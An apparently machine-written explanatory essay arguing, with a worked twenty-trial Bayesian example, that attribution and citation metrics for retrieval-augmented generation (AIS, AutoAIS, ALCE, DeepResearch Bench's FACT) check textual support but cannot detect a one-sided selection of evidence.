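# Why attribution and faithfulness metrics for retrieval-augmented generation miss unrepresentative evidence

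## How retrieval-augmented answers are checked, and when evidence is unrepresentative

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model. A search step first fetches passages from a collection of documents, and the model then writes an answer from them, usually with citations that let a reader open the source behind a sentence. Chatbots with web search, research assistants and many companies' internal help systems work this way. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra's survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* describes a shift from the ranked page of "ten blue links" to conversational search. Readers of a page of links do most of the choosing among sources themselves, but a RAG system does most of it for them before they read the answer.

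Developers judge retrieval-augmented answers largely by support metrics, which score whether passages support an answer's statements by stating or implying them. The best-known are Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), citation precision and citation recall, and faithfulness. They are meant to catch invented facts and misread sources. None of them measures how well the passages represent the rest of the evidence on the question, so an answer that accurately reports the few favourable studies of a treatment can score perfectly even when most studies found no effect.

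### From collection to citation

Retrieval starts with a collection of documents, such as a slice of the web, a set of journal abstracts or a firm's own files. If a study is missing from the collection, no later step can recover it. Studies can be missing because researchers publish some results more readily than others, which causes a distortion called publication bias. Whoever builds the index may also leave out paywalled journals or papers in other languages.

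When a question arrives, a retriever scores the documents and returns the highest-ranked few. BM25, an old and still common scoring rule, scores documents by the words they share with the question. Dense Passage Retrieval, a learned method, compares numerical representations of the question and the passage. *CAR* (2026), a paper on reordering search results, notes that in RAG systems generally, this first search determines which documents any later step can use. The wording of the question can also affect which documents are returned. A search for the "benefits" of a treatment tends to share more words with an abstract that announces benefits than with one that reports "no significant difference".

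Many systems put a second filter, called a reranker or selector, between the search and the model, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and long inputs cost money. Some builders tune this filter for its effect on the model's answers. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) describes a selector that learns to pick the sets of evidence with which the model performs best. Its training leaves out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, since the choice of evidence doesn't change the result. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) distinguishes relevance from usefulness. A relevant passage may contain vague wording or parallel claims that make the model less certain, while clear and decisive evidence often makes it more certain. Favoring evidence that increases certainty is sensible when a question has one right answer, but on a disputed question a contrary finding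 is the kind of passage that lowers certainty, so a filter that rewards certainty would tend to drop it.

Developers can measure what such a filter loses if someone has already listed the evidence. *CURATOR* (2026) reports evidence recall, which here means the share of annotated supporting evidence that the selector keeps. It also reports a stricter score, complete-set coverage, which counts a question as a success only if the selector keeps every annotated piece. But the selector can drop a contrary study that nobody annotated without lowering either score.

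The retrieved set consists of the passages that remain after filtering and are given to the model. They typically appear in a numbered list below the question, with instructions that can strongly affect the answer. *RAG-Stress* (2026), for example, tests how far models rely on supplied documents. The strict version of its prompt instructs the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, to answer concisely even if they appear mistaken, and to "Return one answer, not a list of competing candidates." It also forbids citations because the test needs short answers, whereas the prompt for a citing system would require source numbers. The model may not use every passage it receives, and the sources that appear in its answer form the cited set. A reader who opens every cited source still cannot tell which studies were dropped earlier, or at which step.

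### Representative evidence, and the questions that need it

The evidence pool for a question is everything in the relevant literature or collection that bears on it, whether or not the system retrieved it. A selection from the pool is representative when its findings appear in roughly the same proportions as in the pool, both by number and by weight, since a trial with ten thousand patients should count for more than a trial with forty. A large selection can still be unrepresentative, because a system could retrieve half the pool and take all of it from one side. An evenly split selection can also be unrepresentative. If three quarters of the studies found no effect, an answer that cites two studies that found an effect and two that didn't looks balanced but overstates the evidence for an effect. A selection can also match a collection closely and still misrepresent the literature if the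 collection itself is lopsided.

Philosophers also speak of evidence supporting a hypothesis, but they mean a different relation from the textual one that support metrics check. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, distinguishes overall support, the probability of a hypothesis given the total evidence, from incremental support, the increase in its probability from a piece of evidence. For example, the report of trial 3 completely supports the sentence "Trial 3 found a benefit" in the textual sense. It also gives incremental support to the hypothesis that the treatment works, by making it somewhat more probable. The overall support for that hypothesis depends on all the other trials as well, so a reader can't judge it from the report of trial 3 alone.

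Many questions can be answered without a representative selection of evidence. Someone who wants the date of a treaty or the wording of a section of a statute needs one reliable passage, and more passages that repeat it would add nothing. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, states formally that irrelevant evidence can be omitted because it does not change the probability of a hypothesis. Once a reader has the current official text of the statute, a newspaper's paraphrase is close to irrelevant in this sense. An instruction to return a single answer does no harm for such questions. A one-sided selection does not always mislead, either. One favourable trial is enough to answer "Has any trial found a benefit?", however many null trials there are.

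Representativeness matters when an answer has to sum up many findings or weigh a dispute. Each finding included or omitted can change the answer to whether a treatment works, whether minimum wages reduce employment, or how critics received a film. The form of a question doesn't reliably show whether it is of this kind. The date of an ancient battle seems like a simple lookup, but if historians disagree, answering requires weighing sources. Conversely, a single passage may be enough to answer a broad question if it comes from a careful review of the whole pool of evidence, although the answer then depends on how the reviewer searched for and selected that evidence.

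### Twenty trials and two answers

Suppose researchers have run 20 trials of a treatment, all equal in size and quality. Trials 1 to 5 found a benefit, and trials 6 to 20 (the null trials) found none. Someone asks a RAG system whether the treatment works, and the retriever returns five passages, which report trials 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The model writes Answer A, which has four sentences. Each accurately reports the benefit found in one of trials 1 to 4 and cites that trial. Answer A does not mention trial 6.

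Answer B comes from another system with a different retrieved set. It also has four cited sentences, and it accurately reports one favourable trial and three null ones, the same proportion as in the pool.

Both answers cite 4 of the 20 trials, or 20 percent of the pool, and every sentence in both is true. Answer A never claims that the treatment works, but a reader who asked whether it does and got four reports of benefit will probably conclude that it does. Most of the distortion came from the search step, which retrieved only one of the fifteen null trials. The model then left that one out. A random draw of five trials from the pool would include at least four favourable ones, as this search did, only about once in 200 tries.

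How far should four favourable trials move a reader? Assume that the trials are independent, and that each reports a benefit with probability 0.8 if the treatment works and 0.2 if it does not. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed results if the treatment works, divided by their probability if it does not. By Bayes' theorem a reader multiplies the odds held beforehand by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, works through a case of the same shape, with two hypotheses about the proportion of white balls in an urn and a run of white draws. Favourable trials take the place of white balls here. If the four trials in Answer A were random draws, the ratio would be

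(0.8 / 0.2)⁴ = 4⁴ = 256.

That is 256 to 1 in favour of "works", and a reader who began at even odds should now be 99.6 percent confident.

With all twenty trials on the table, each favourable trial multiplies the odds by 4 and each null trial divides them by 4, because 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4. Five null trials cancel the five favourable ones and ten remain:

4⁵ × (1/4)¹⁵ = (1/4)¹⁰ = 1 / 1,048,576.

The full pool therefore favours "does not work" by about a million to 1. If the trials in Answer B are treated as random draws, they give 4 × (1/4)³ = 1/16, or 16 to 1 against the treatment. This is much weaker evidence than the full pool provides, as expected from four trials, but it also favours "does not work". An answer with two favourable and two null trials would leave the odds unchanged.

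Now suppose that the four trials in Answer A are there because of a rule: whenever the pool contains at least four favourable trials, show four of them. Under this rule the sight of four favourable trials carries only one piece of information, namely that the pool has at least four. If the treatment works, this is practically certain, since the chance of fewer than four successes in twenty trials at 0.8 each is below one in a billion. If the treatment does not work, the chances of zero, one, two and three favourable trials out of twenty are

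0.0115 + 0.0576 + 0.1369 + 0.2054 = 0.4114,

which leaves a probability of 0.5886 for four or more. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.5886, or about 1.7. The same four reports that seemed to favour the treatment by 256 to 1 now favour it by 1.7 to 1, and the reader who began at even odds should stop at 63 percent.

This result depends on the size of the pool and on the assumed rate of 0.2 for chance successes. With forty trials behind the same rule, the ratio falls to about 1.03, so four successes selected from a large literature provide almost no evidence for the treatment. At a chance rate of 0.05, four flukes in twenty trials would be unusual, so four selected successes would still favour the treatment by about 63 to 1. However, a reader who mistook them for random draws would then make a much larger error, arriving at a ratio of 65,536 to 1, while the twenty trials together would count against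 the treatment by roughly 13,000 to 1.

Answer A's reader lacks two kinds of information, which philosophers call undercutting and rebutting defeaters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evidence* (2006) illustrates both with a man who tells you that his name is Fritz. Learning that he is a pathological liar is an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the link between his testimony and his name. Credible testimony from someone else that his name is Leopold is a rebutting defeater, because it counts directly against the conclusion. In Answer A's case, knowledge of the selection rule is an undercutting defeater for the four favourable trials and reduces 256 to 1.7, and the fifteen null trials are rebutting defeaters.

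### The requirement of total evidence

All of these calculations are correct, both the 256 to 1 relative to four random favourable trials and the million to 1 against relative to all twenty. The requirement of total evidence determines which figure a reasoner should use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* traces this principle to a book the philosopher published in 1950. Carnap (1955), in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, explains that every judgment of inductive probability is relative to some evidence, and that if a speaker names none, we should take it to be all the relevant information available to that speaker. A juror who calls the defendant very probably innocent means relative to everything presented at the trial, plus the juror's general knowledge. In Schurz's recent restatement, a rational estimate of a hypothesis takes into account all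 the relevant evidence available to the person. He gives the everyday example that when two weather forecasters disagree, one should not rely on one and ignore the other.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked in 1957 why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a proof that a person who maximises expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before choosing, and does better whenever the evidence could change the choice. Schurz illustrates the proof with an umbrella. The probability of rain is 20 percent, and carrying the umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, against 0 for leaving it at home. Carrying it has an expected value of −0.2,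 so the better choice is to leave it at home. If the barometer falls, the probability of rain rises to 95 percent and the expected value of carrying the umbrella rises to 2.8. Someone who checks the barometer therefore gains on the days when it falls and loses nothing on the others.

The proof holds only when examining more evidence takes almost no effort, which makes the requirement hard to apply. Suppes doubted that anyone could follow it as a working rule. He pointed out that people forecast the weather without listing their evidence, and that statisticians often leave out part of their experimental data because using all of it would be too unwieldy. Similarly, a RAG system cannot fit a whole literature into a prompt, let alone into four sentences. The requirement also depends on whose evidence counts. A reader of Answer A who has no reason to suspect selection may use everything available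 to them and still arrive at 256 to 1. The trials that would correct the error were in the system's collection, so whoever designs the search and the answer is responsible for representing them. Representative evidence is a weaker demand than total evidence, and a short answer can meet it. Answer B does so with four citations, though a single sentence reporting that 5 of 20 trials found a benefit would be better still.

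## Attributable to Identified Sources: the human test of support

Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) is a test that people apply by reading machine-written text beside its source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed it because studies of invented content in such text used different terms and instructions, which made their results hard to compare. According to *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), AIS pioneered measuring how well cited sources support a statement, and most later work on citation quality has taken the same approach.

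### "According to P, s"

Under the definition, a system that outputs a statement *s* must also supply *P*, some parts of a corpus *K*. *K* might be the whole of Wikipedia and *P* a single paragraph. The statement is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

The hearer may do some simple reasoning. Rashkin and colleagues use a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, "Wonderwall Music", as November 1968. The paragraph does not give his age at the time, but a hearer can work it out, so it is fair to say that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out.

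Sentences in a conversation usually depend on earlier ones for their meaning. Suppose a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it was released, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that reply on its own, so AIS applies to its explicature, a linguists' term for the full statement that a sentence expresses in its context. Rashkin and colleagues define an explicature as a paraphrase that is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence and that a person can understand without the earlier conversation. Here the explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and it would be the same if the system had replied only "25 years old". The reply "the band was The Beatles" has no explicature because nothing in the conversation shows which band it refers to, so it fails AIS before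 anyone looks at a source. AIS does not apply to questions or commands.

### Two questions for the raters

Human raters work in two stages. They first read the output and any earlier conversation, without the source, and say whether they can understand all of the information in the output. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at this stage because raters tend to use it to fill gaps in a vague answer. Raters who understand the output then see the source and say whether it fully supports everything in the output.

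Under the instructions, one unsupported detail fails the whole output. If the source gives only 1904 as the date the New York subway opened, for example, an output that gives "late 1904" fails. An output also fails if it misrepresents the source through misleading wording or by leaving out important context.

Nine trained, full-time annotators applied the test to four datasets: two of conversational question answering, one of news summaries and one of sentences describing tables. Five annotators judged each output, and the majority decided. The scores mostly matched expectations. On one of the conversational datasets, about 88 percent of interpretable answers passed when models could read the source document while writing, compared with 22 to 25 percent for similar models without the document. For news, a system that copied sentences from the article passed 99 percent of the time, but the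 human-written reference summaries passed only 54 percent of the time, apparently because journalists had included facts from outside the article. For example, one summary mentioned that Blackpool's football club was bottom of its league, which was not in the article.

Pairs of annotators gave the same attribution verdict 88 to 92 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across the four datasets. Rashkin and colleagues also compared the annotators with two of the paper's authors on small samples from two datasets, where alpha was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61. The two authors judged more strictly, and most disagreements involved vague wording. Trained people can therefore apply the test fairly consistently, though borderline cases remain.

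Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude several judgments from the framework. Raters must ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy, since source quality is a matter for complementary metrics. Rashkin and colleagues assume that the source is a reference and leave the choice of trustworthy sources to the system. Raters also don't assess whether a statement is factually true or relevant to the question. For example, when asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, one model named the bands at its forefront, and its answer still passed.

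A source-quality check would not expose the one-sided answer in the twenty-trial example. Source quality, as the rater instructions use the term, is a property of a single document. All twenty trials are equally good, so the four favourable trials that Answer A cites would pass this check too.

### Why unseen evidence cannot change the score

The corpus *K* appears in the definition of AIS only as the place that *P* comes from. Raters never look at the rest of it. Their verdict depends on the statement, its context and *P*, so it has the form

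score = f(*s*, context, *P*).

Replacing every other document in *K* while keeping the answer and *P* fixed cannot change the score, because none of the function's inputs change.

In the twenty-trial example, Answer A and Answer B both score 100 percent, because the report cited for each sentence supports it. Answer A cites four favourable reports, and its score would be the same whatever the other sixteen trials had found. If all sixteen had found a benefit, Answer A would be a fair sample of twenty favourable trials, and on the probabilities assumed earlier, the full evidence would favour the treatment by about a trillion to 1. If none of the sixteen had found a benefit, Answer A would cite every favourable trial, and the full evidence would count against the treatment by about 17 million to 1.

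The argument applies to any score computed only from an answer and its passages, whether a person or a program does the judging, and however accurately. More careful raters would make fewer mistakes about whether *P* supports *s*, but they still couldn't tell whether *P* is a representative selection.

In practice, changing the collection usually changes what the search returns, so *P* and the answer would change too. The score would change only if the new passages supported the new answer better or worse than the old passages supported the old one. A system that moved from Answer A to Answer B would not score higher.

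Some passages also describe the evidence pool. If *P* included a review reporting that 5 of 20 trials found a benefit, a rater could fail an answer that reported only the five for leaving out important context. The rater would be relying on the review's description of the pool and would give the same verdict even if the review were out of date. A rater who already knew about the null trials might also object to Answer A, but under the guidelines, raters should assume nothing beyond what the text conveys.

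Another possibility is to show raters more passages. Xu and colleagues criticise AIS for rating a citation as if the uncited sources had no bearing on it. In their method, raters read everything that the search returned, so they can mark down a citation when a better one was available. In one of their examples, a response cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia, when a physics book would be a more credible source. For Answer A, raters using this method would see trial 6, the one null trial that the search returned, but not the fourteen null trials that it missed. They would also still be judging the citations for each statement, and the best source for a sentence about trial 1 is the report of trial 1.

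AIS can penalise a more representative answer. Suppose the model behind Answer A had learned about the null trials during training and added, correctly, "Fifteen other trials found no benefit". The four cited reports do not support that sentence, so it fails, and under the original all-or-nothing rule the whole answer fails with it. The Blackpool summary failed in the same way. This is the right result for a test of support, since a reader couldn't verify the added sentence from the cited reports. But a developer who optimises for AIS alone has a reason to remove the sentence.

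### What an answer states and what it suggests

AIS does catch some overstatements about the evidence. If Answer A had said "Most trials find a benefit" and cited its four trials, it would have failed, because four trial reports can't establish what most trials find. It would have failed even if 18 of the 20 trials had been favourable, making the sentence true.

Other broad statements pass the test. "Several trials have found a benefit" is plainly supported. "The treatment is effective" also passes if its only source is the report of trial 1 and that report concludes that the treatment is effective, because a hearer can affirm "According to the report of trial 1, the treatment is effective". The rater judges the sentence with "According to" in front of it, but the reader of the answer usually sees a flat assertion followed by a citation.

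Answer A misleads without overstating anything. It does so through what the philosopher Paul Grice called an implicature, something a speaker conveys without stating it. Grice argued that implicatures arise because listeners assume the speaker is cooperating, and in particular is giving as much information as the conversation calls for. If you ask a colleague whether a restaurant is good and she replies that four of her friends liked it, you will assume that her friends generally liked it. If she knows that fifteen others disliked it, she has misled you without saying anything false. She could have added "but fifteen others didn't" without contradicting herself, which shows that the suggestion was not part of her statement.

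Answer A likewise suggests that its four trials are typical. Readers make this assumption even though a language model may not intend to suggest anything. Rashkin and colleagues cite Grice when they warn that annotators may treat a system's output as they would a cooperative person's. But their test excludes implicatures, because an explicature preserves only truth-conditional meaning. The explicature of Answer A's opening sentence is that trial 1 found a benefit from the treatment, and the report of trial 1 fully supports that.

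Extending the test to implicatures would not solve the problem. Raters would then have to decide whether, according to the four cited reports, the four trials are typical. The reports don't contain that information, so Answer A would fail. Answer B would fail for the same reason, even though its selection of trials matches the pool. Only someone who knows about the other trials can tell the two answers apart.

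### AIS as a precondition

Rashkin and colleagues proposed AIS as a precondition, or as one metric to use alongside others, not as a complete measure of quality. They called checking text against a known source "necessary but not sufficient". This is a good defence of the 2021 paper, but whether it also covers later practice depends on what other researchers measured alongside AIS.

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, used AIS to evaluate a system that finds sources for a finished text and edits the text to agree with them. They scored each sentence separately and averaged the results. They also automated the test with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another. The automatic version, now usually called AutoAIS, is

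score = average over sentences *s* of [ maximum over snippets *e* of NLI(*e*, *s*) ],

where NLI(*e*, *s*) is the model's probability that the evidence snippet *e* implies the sentence *s*.

Because the formula takes the maximum, contrary evidence can't lower the score even when it is among the snippets. Suppose an answer says "The treatment works", and the model assigns a probability of 0.95 that the report of trial 1 implies this. Adding all fifteen null reports, each with a probability near zero, leaves the score at 0.95. A human rater who read all sixteen reports would probably refuse to say that, according to them, the treatment works. AutoAIS in this form misses some contradictions that the human test can catch.

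Gao and colleagues note that attribution does not guarantee correctness, and that an editor could score 100 percent on attribution by replacing the text with any retrieved document, since a document always supports itself. To prevent this, they also measure preservation, which is how much of the original text's intent and wording survives. This follows the advice to use AIS alongside other metrics, but because preservation compares the new text with the old one, an edit that made a one-sided text more representative could lower the preservation score.

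*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) reported AIS scores as its main result. Each system received a question and returned a short answer with one supporting passage from Wikipedia. A system's AIS score was the share of questions on which most raters judged the answer attributable to the passage. The best system scored 65.5 percent, although 41.1 percent of its answers exactly matched the reference answers. Another system matched the reference answers more often, at 50.1 percent, but had an AIS score of 46.0 percent.

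The study's definition of accuracy does little harm for its short factual questions, because one good passage is usually enough to answer them. But Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about the answer to a question, and that each opinion may have its own supporting paragraph. All such answers count as correctly attributed. In the twenty-trial example, a system could answer "yes" and cite trial 1, or "no" and cite trial 6, and either answer would count as fully accurate. Bohnet and colleagues leave the detection of bias in web sources to other research. They expect users to inspect the sources and judge them for themselves, but a user who inspected the four trials in Answer A would find nothing wrong with them.

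The same study also used AutoAIS to choose sources. In one setup, a model answered from memory, and a search using both the question and the answer returned 50 passages. Choosing the passage with the highest AutoAIS score raised the human AIS score from 55.6 to 59.0 percent. This is a reasonable way to find a source for a date, but on a disputed question it selects whichever passage agrees best with the answer the model has already given. Bohnet and colleagues warn against using AutoAIS to evaluate a system that includes it as a component, and they used only human ratings for these systems.

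AutoAIS is also more reliable for comparing systems than for judging single answers. Bohnet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between AutoAIS and human AIS across systems, but a much lower and more variable one across individual questions. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers against human judgments of support. The best scorer on short answers, an entailment model, scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.53 on a set of long answers. Better scorers could reduce these errors in judging support, but a scorer that matched the human judgments perfectly would still give Answer A full marks.

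Recent work still uses this family of scores. *LAQuer* (2025) computes AutoAIS with the same kind of entailment model as the 2022 studies. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, describes attribution as one of the most widely studied aspects of evidence-based text generation, and notes that attribution metrics do not assess factual correctness. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cautions that its support scores do not show whether the model relied on the evidence it cited.

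Some scores have names that suggest they measure more than support. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes three of the AIS authors, uses a "factuality score" for answers based on a supplied document. Two language models act as judges, and an answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model, lists the same benchmark under "Factuality", although it explains that the judges check answers against the supplied text.

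Cheng and colleagues treat support as only one part of quality. Their judges also disqualify evasive answers, such as a summary of a wind energy report that says only that wind energy is clean and renewable but "has some challenges too". The leaderboard averages the result with scores for questions about images, facts recalled from memory and web search. Web search is the part where a system has to find its own evidence and could therefore make a one-sided selection. But Cheng and colleagues kept only search questions for which three raters agreed that the answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. This makes the answers easy to grade and excludes most questions on which studies disagree.

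## Citation precision and citation recall

Citation recall and citation precision score the individual statements and citations in an answer, which usually has several sentences with one or more sources each. Recall falls when a statement lacks adequate sources, and precision falls when a cited source doesn't help support the statement it follows. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used both measures to audit commercial products by hand. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one behind RARR) automated them in the ALCE benchmark.

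### Two fractions

In both studies the measures have the same general form:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements in the answer

citation precision = citations that help to support their statement / citations in the answer

Liu and colleagues calculate citation recall over all statements about the outside world, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic". They exclude the few sentences that need no source, such as a chatbot's remarks about itself. Their annotators then apply the AIS test to each remaining statement and its cited pages.

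A citation that supports the whole statement counts towards precision. One that supports only part of it counts if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. For example, a sentence might say that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, citing one page for each benefit. Neither page is enough, but both count. Writing T_fs for the fully supporting citations, T_ps for the partial ones that qualify and N for all citations in the answer,

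citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N.

Liu and colleagues point out that an answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision. In one of their illustrations, all three statements have full support but only three of the eight citations count toward precision, so recall is 100 percent and precision is 37.5 percent. They combine the two in citation F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

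### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023. The queries ranged from old Google searches to debate topics and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and 34 annotators judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of statements, and 74.5 percent of citations supported the statement they were attached to.

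| Engine | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

YouChat lowers the average recall considerably; the other three engines average 65 percent. Annotators tended to find engines with more precise citations less useful, with a correlation of −0.96, though that figure is based on only four engines. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this pattern, since engines whose sentences stayed closer to the cited pages had higher precision. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate statements about biological evolution and cited them well, but they mostly didn't answer the question.

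Citation recall was lowest on the exam essays, where the choice of evidence matters most because an engine can rarely take the answer from a single page. It averaged 44.3 percent on those essays, compared with 63.4 percent on Google queries with a short factual answer.

### How ALCE decides that a citation is superfluous

ALCE replaces the annotators with an entailment model, written φ. The function φ(premise, statement) returns 1 if the model judges that the premise implies the statement, and 0 otherwise. For a statement *s* with a set of cited passages *C*, ALCE joins the passages into one text and computes

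recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0.

The answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences. For precision, ALCE tests each citation *c* in turn. It calls *c* irrelevant if both of these hold:

φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.

A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the statement alone and the other cited passages support the statement without it. A citation scores 1 if its statement has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's precision is the average score over its citations.

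Suppose an answer says "Trials 1 and 2 found a benefit" and cites the reports of trials 1, 2 and 3. Together the reports imply the sentence, so its recall is 1. The citation of trial 3 is irrelevant because that report does not imply the sentence on its own, and the other two imply it without trial 3. The other two citations are relevant because removing either one leaves the sentence unsupported. Precision is therefore 2/3. Redundant citations do not lower precision if each source is sufficient on its own, because Gao and colleagues did not want to penalize writers for supporting a medical claim with two sources.

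The rule penalises citing a source to show contrary evidence. If the sentence "Trial 1 found a benefit" cites both the report of trial 1 and the contrary report of trial 6, the second citation counts as irrelevant and precision drops to 1/2. Human raters following Liu and colleagues' guidelines, which class contradictory pages as no support, would also give that citation no credit. A writer can avoid the penalty by stating what trial 6 found instead of only citing it.

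ALCE also mislabels some passages that partly support a statement. If one passage supports half of a statement and two others together support all of it, ALCE marks the first as irrelevant. Its automatic verdicts matched human judgments 85.1 percent of the time for recall and 77.6 percent for precision. People had accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE flagged as irrelevant.

The benchmark has 3,000 questions in three equal sets. Given the top five passages for each question, ChatGPT scored 73.6 percent for recall and 72.5 percent for precision on ambiguous factual questions. It scored 51.1 and 50.0 percent on "explain like I'm five" questions from Reddit, and about 20 percent on both measures for questions whose answer is a list. The models tested are long out of date, but the measures are still used.

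### Recall of what?

The term "recall" comes from document search, where it means the share of all relevant documents that the search found, so it accounts for the documents the search missed. Citation recall divides by the number of statements in the answer instead, so it counts unsupported statements but not relevant studies that the system failed to find. "Precision" changes less in meaning, because in both settings it divides by what the system returned.

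Gao and colleagues use "recall" in two senses. Besides citation recall, they report retrieval recall, the share of the reference answers that appear in the retrieved passages. For the ambiguous questions, the top five passages contained 56.8 percent of those answers. A model that cited these passages perfectly could score 100 percent for citation recall even though the passages lacked more than two fifths of the answers.

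In the twenty-trial example, each answer has four statements and four citations, and every citation supports its statement:

| Measure | Divides by | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | statements in the answer | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Citation precision | citations in the answer | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Evidence recall | trials in the pool | 4/20 | 4/20 |
| Share of cited trials that are favourable (pool: 5/20) | trials cited | 4/4 | 1/4 |

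Someone who reads 100 percent citation recall as coverage of the literature overstates that coverage by a factor of five. Evidence recall corrects this error, and researchers can compute it where a published medical review lists the studies. But it doesn't distinguish A from B either, and only the measure in the last row does.

The choice of documents can still affect a support score indirectly. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, kept the model fixed and changed the documents. Annotators checked each answer only against its own documents. They found support for 85 percent of GPT-3.5's sentences when it used documents retrieved by WebGPT, and for 73 percent when it used documents gathered by people. The model followed the WebGPT documents more closely, but that doesn't necessarily mean they represented the evidence better.

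### From search engines to research agents

Deep research agents search the web many times and write long reports with dozens of citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 100 expert-written tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. For its citation score, FACT, a language model extracts each statement with the web address cited for it, removes duplicates, then reads the cited page and decides whether it supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statement-address pairs that pass, so it is a form of citation precision. Effective citations are the number of pairs that pass per task.

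Among the 2025 agents, Perplexity Deep Research had the highest accuracy, at 90.2 percent, with 31 effective citations per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had 81.4 percent accuracy and 111 effective citations, OpenAI Deep Research 78.0 percent and 41, and Grok Deeper Search 83.6 percent and 8. FACT covers only statements with a cited address, so it excludes uncited statements and has no counterpart to citation recall.

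Du and colleagues present FACT as a test of how well agents retrieve and collect information, but it checks only the pages cited in the finished report. Counting effective citations improves on a bare percentage because it rewards breadth, but it doesn't reward balance. An answer that cited all five favourable trials would score 5, against 4 for Answer B. A companion score for report quality goes beyond the cited pages, since a judge compares each report with a reference report on the same task. However, Gemini's research agent wrote the reference reports, and nothing guarantees that it selected representative evidence.

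Some of the cited pages may never have existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links in answers to the same tasks from two research agents and eight language models with web search. Of these links, between 3 and 13 percent, depending on the system, were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Gemini's research agent had the most effective citations but also the highest rate of such links. This check uses the live web and the archive, but only to test links that the system itself supplied.

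A reliable score also needs a reliable checker. Ding and colleagues compared automatic scorers on the same statements, evidence and human labels. On the long answers where one entailment model scored 0.53, close to chance, BERTScore, which measures similarity in wording, did best, at 0.91. When they chose the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, it scored 0.17 lower on average than the best scorer for that dataset. A language model used as a judge never fell close to chance, but it cost about a hundred times as much and gave no usable score for 15 percent of the items.

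Citation scores from different kinds of questions are therefore hard to compare, even when the same program produced them. Ding and colleagues do not show that better scorers would change the ranking of whole systems. Their audit uses other documents only in a separate task, where a scorer must rank a relevant passage above the rest. The labels for that task record which passages are relevant but not whether any of them contradict each other.

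In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace citation errors to the agents that introduced them. In the systems they study, some agents search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers start from an unsupported sentence in the report and work backwards, checking each agent's output against the inputs it received. They sort errors into four types: the agent invented something, relied on uncited input, gave no citations, or gave too few. On 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, Nvidia's AI-Q had a citation recall of 58.7 percent, and 84.7 percent of the errors in its reports began with the orchestrator. About 30 percent of the orchestrator's errors were inventions, and the rest were citation mistakes. The automatic verdicts matched human ones on 76 percent of a small sample.

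This is useful for repairing citations, but the tracing starts from sentences in the report. In the twenty-trial example, the search returned trial 6 and the model left it out. Answer A has no faulty sentence to trace, and omission is not one of the four types, so the method would detect no error. When an agent extracts a snippet, the judge does compare it with the full document to see whether the cut removed necessary context, but it does not compare one document with another.

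### Better scores through omission

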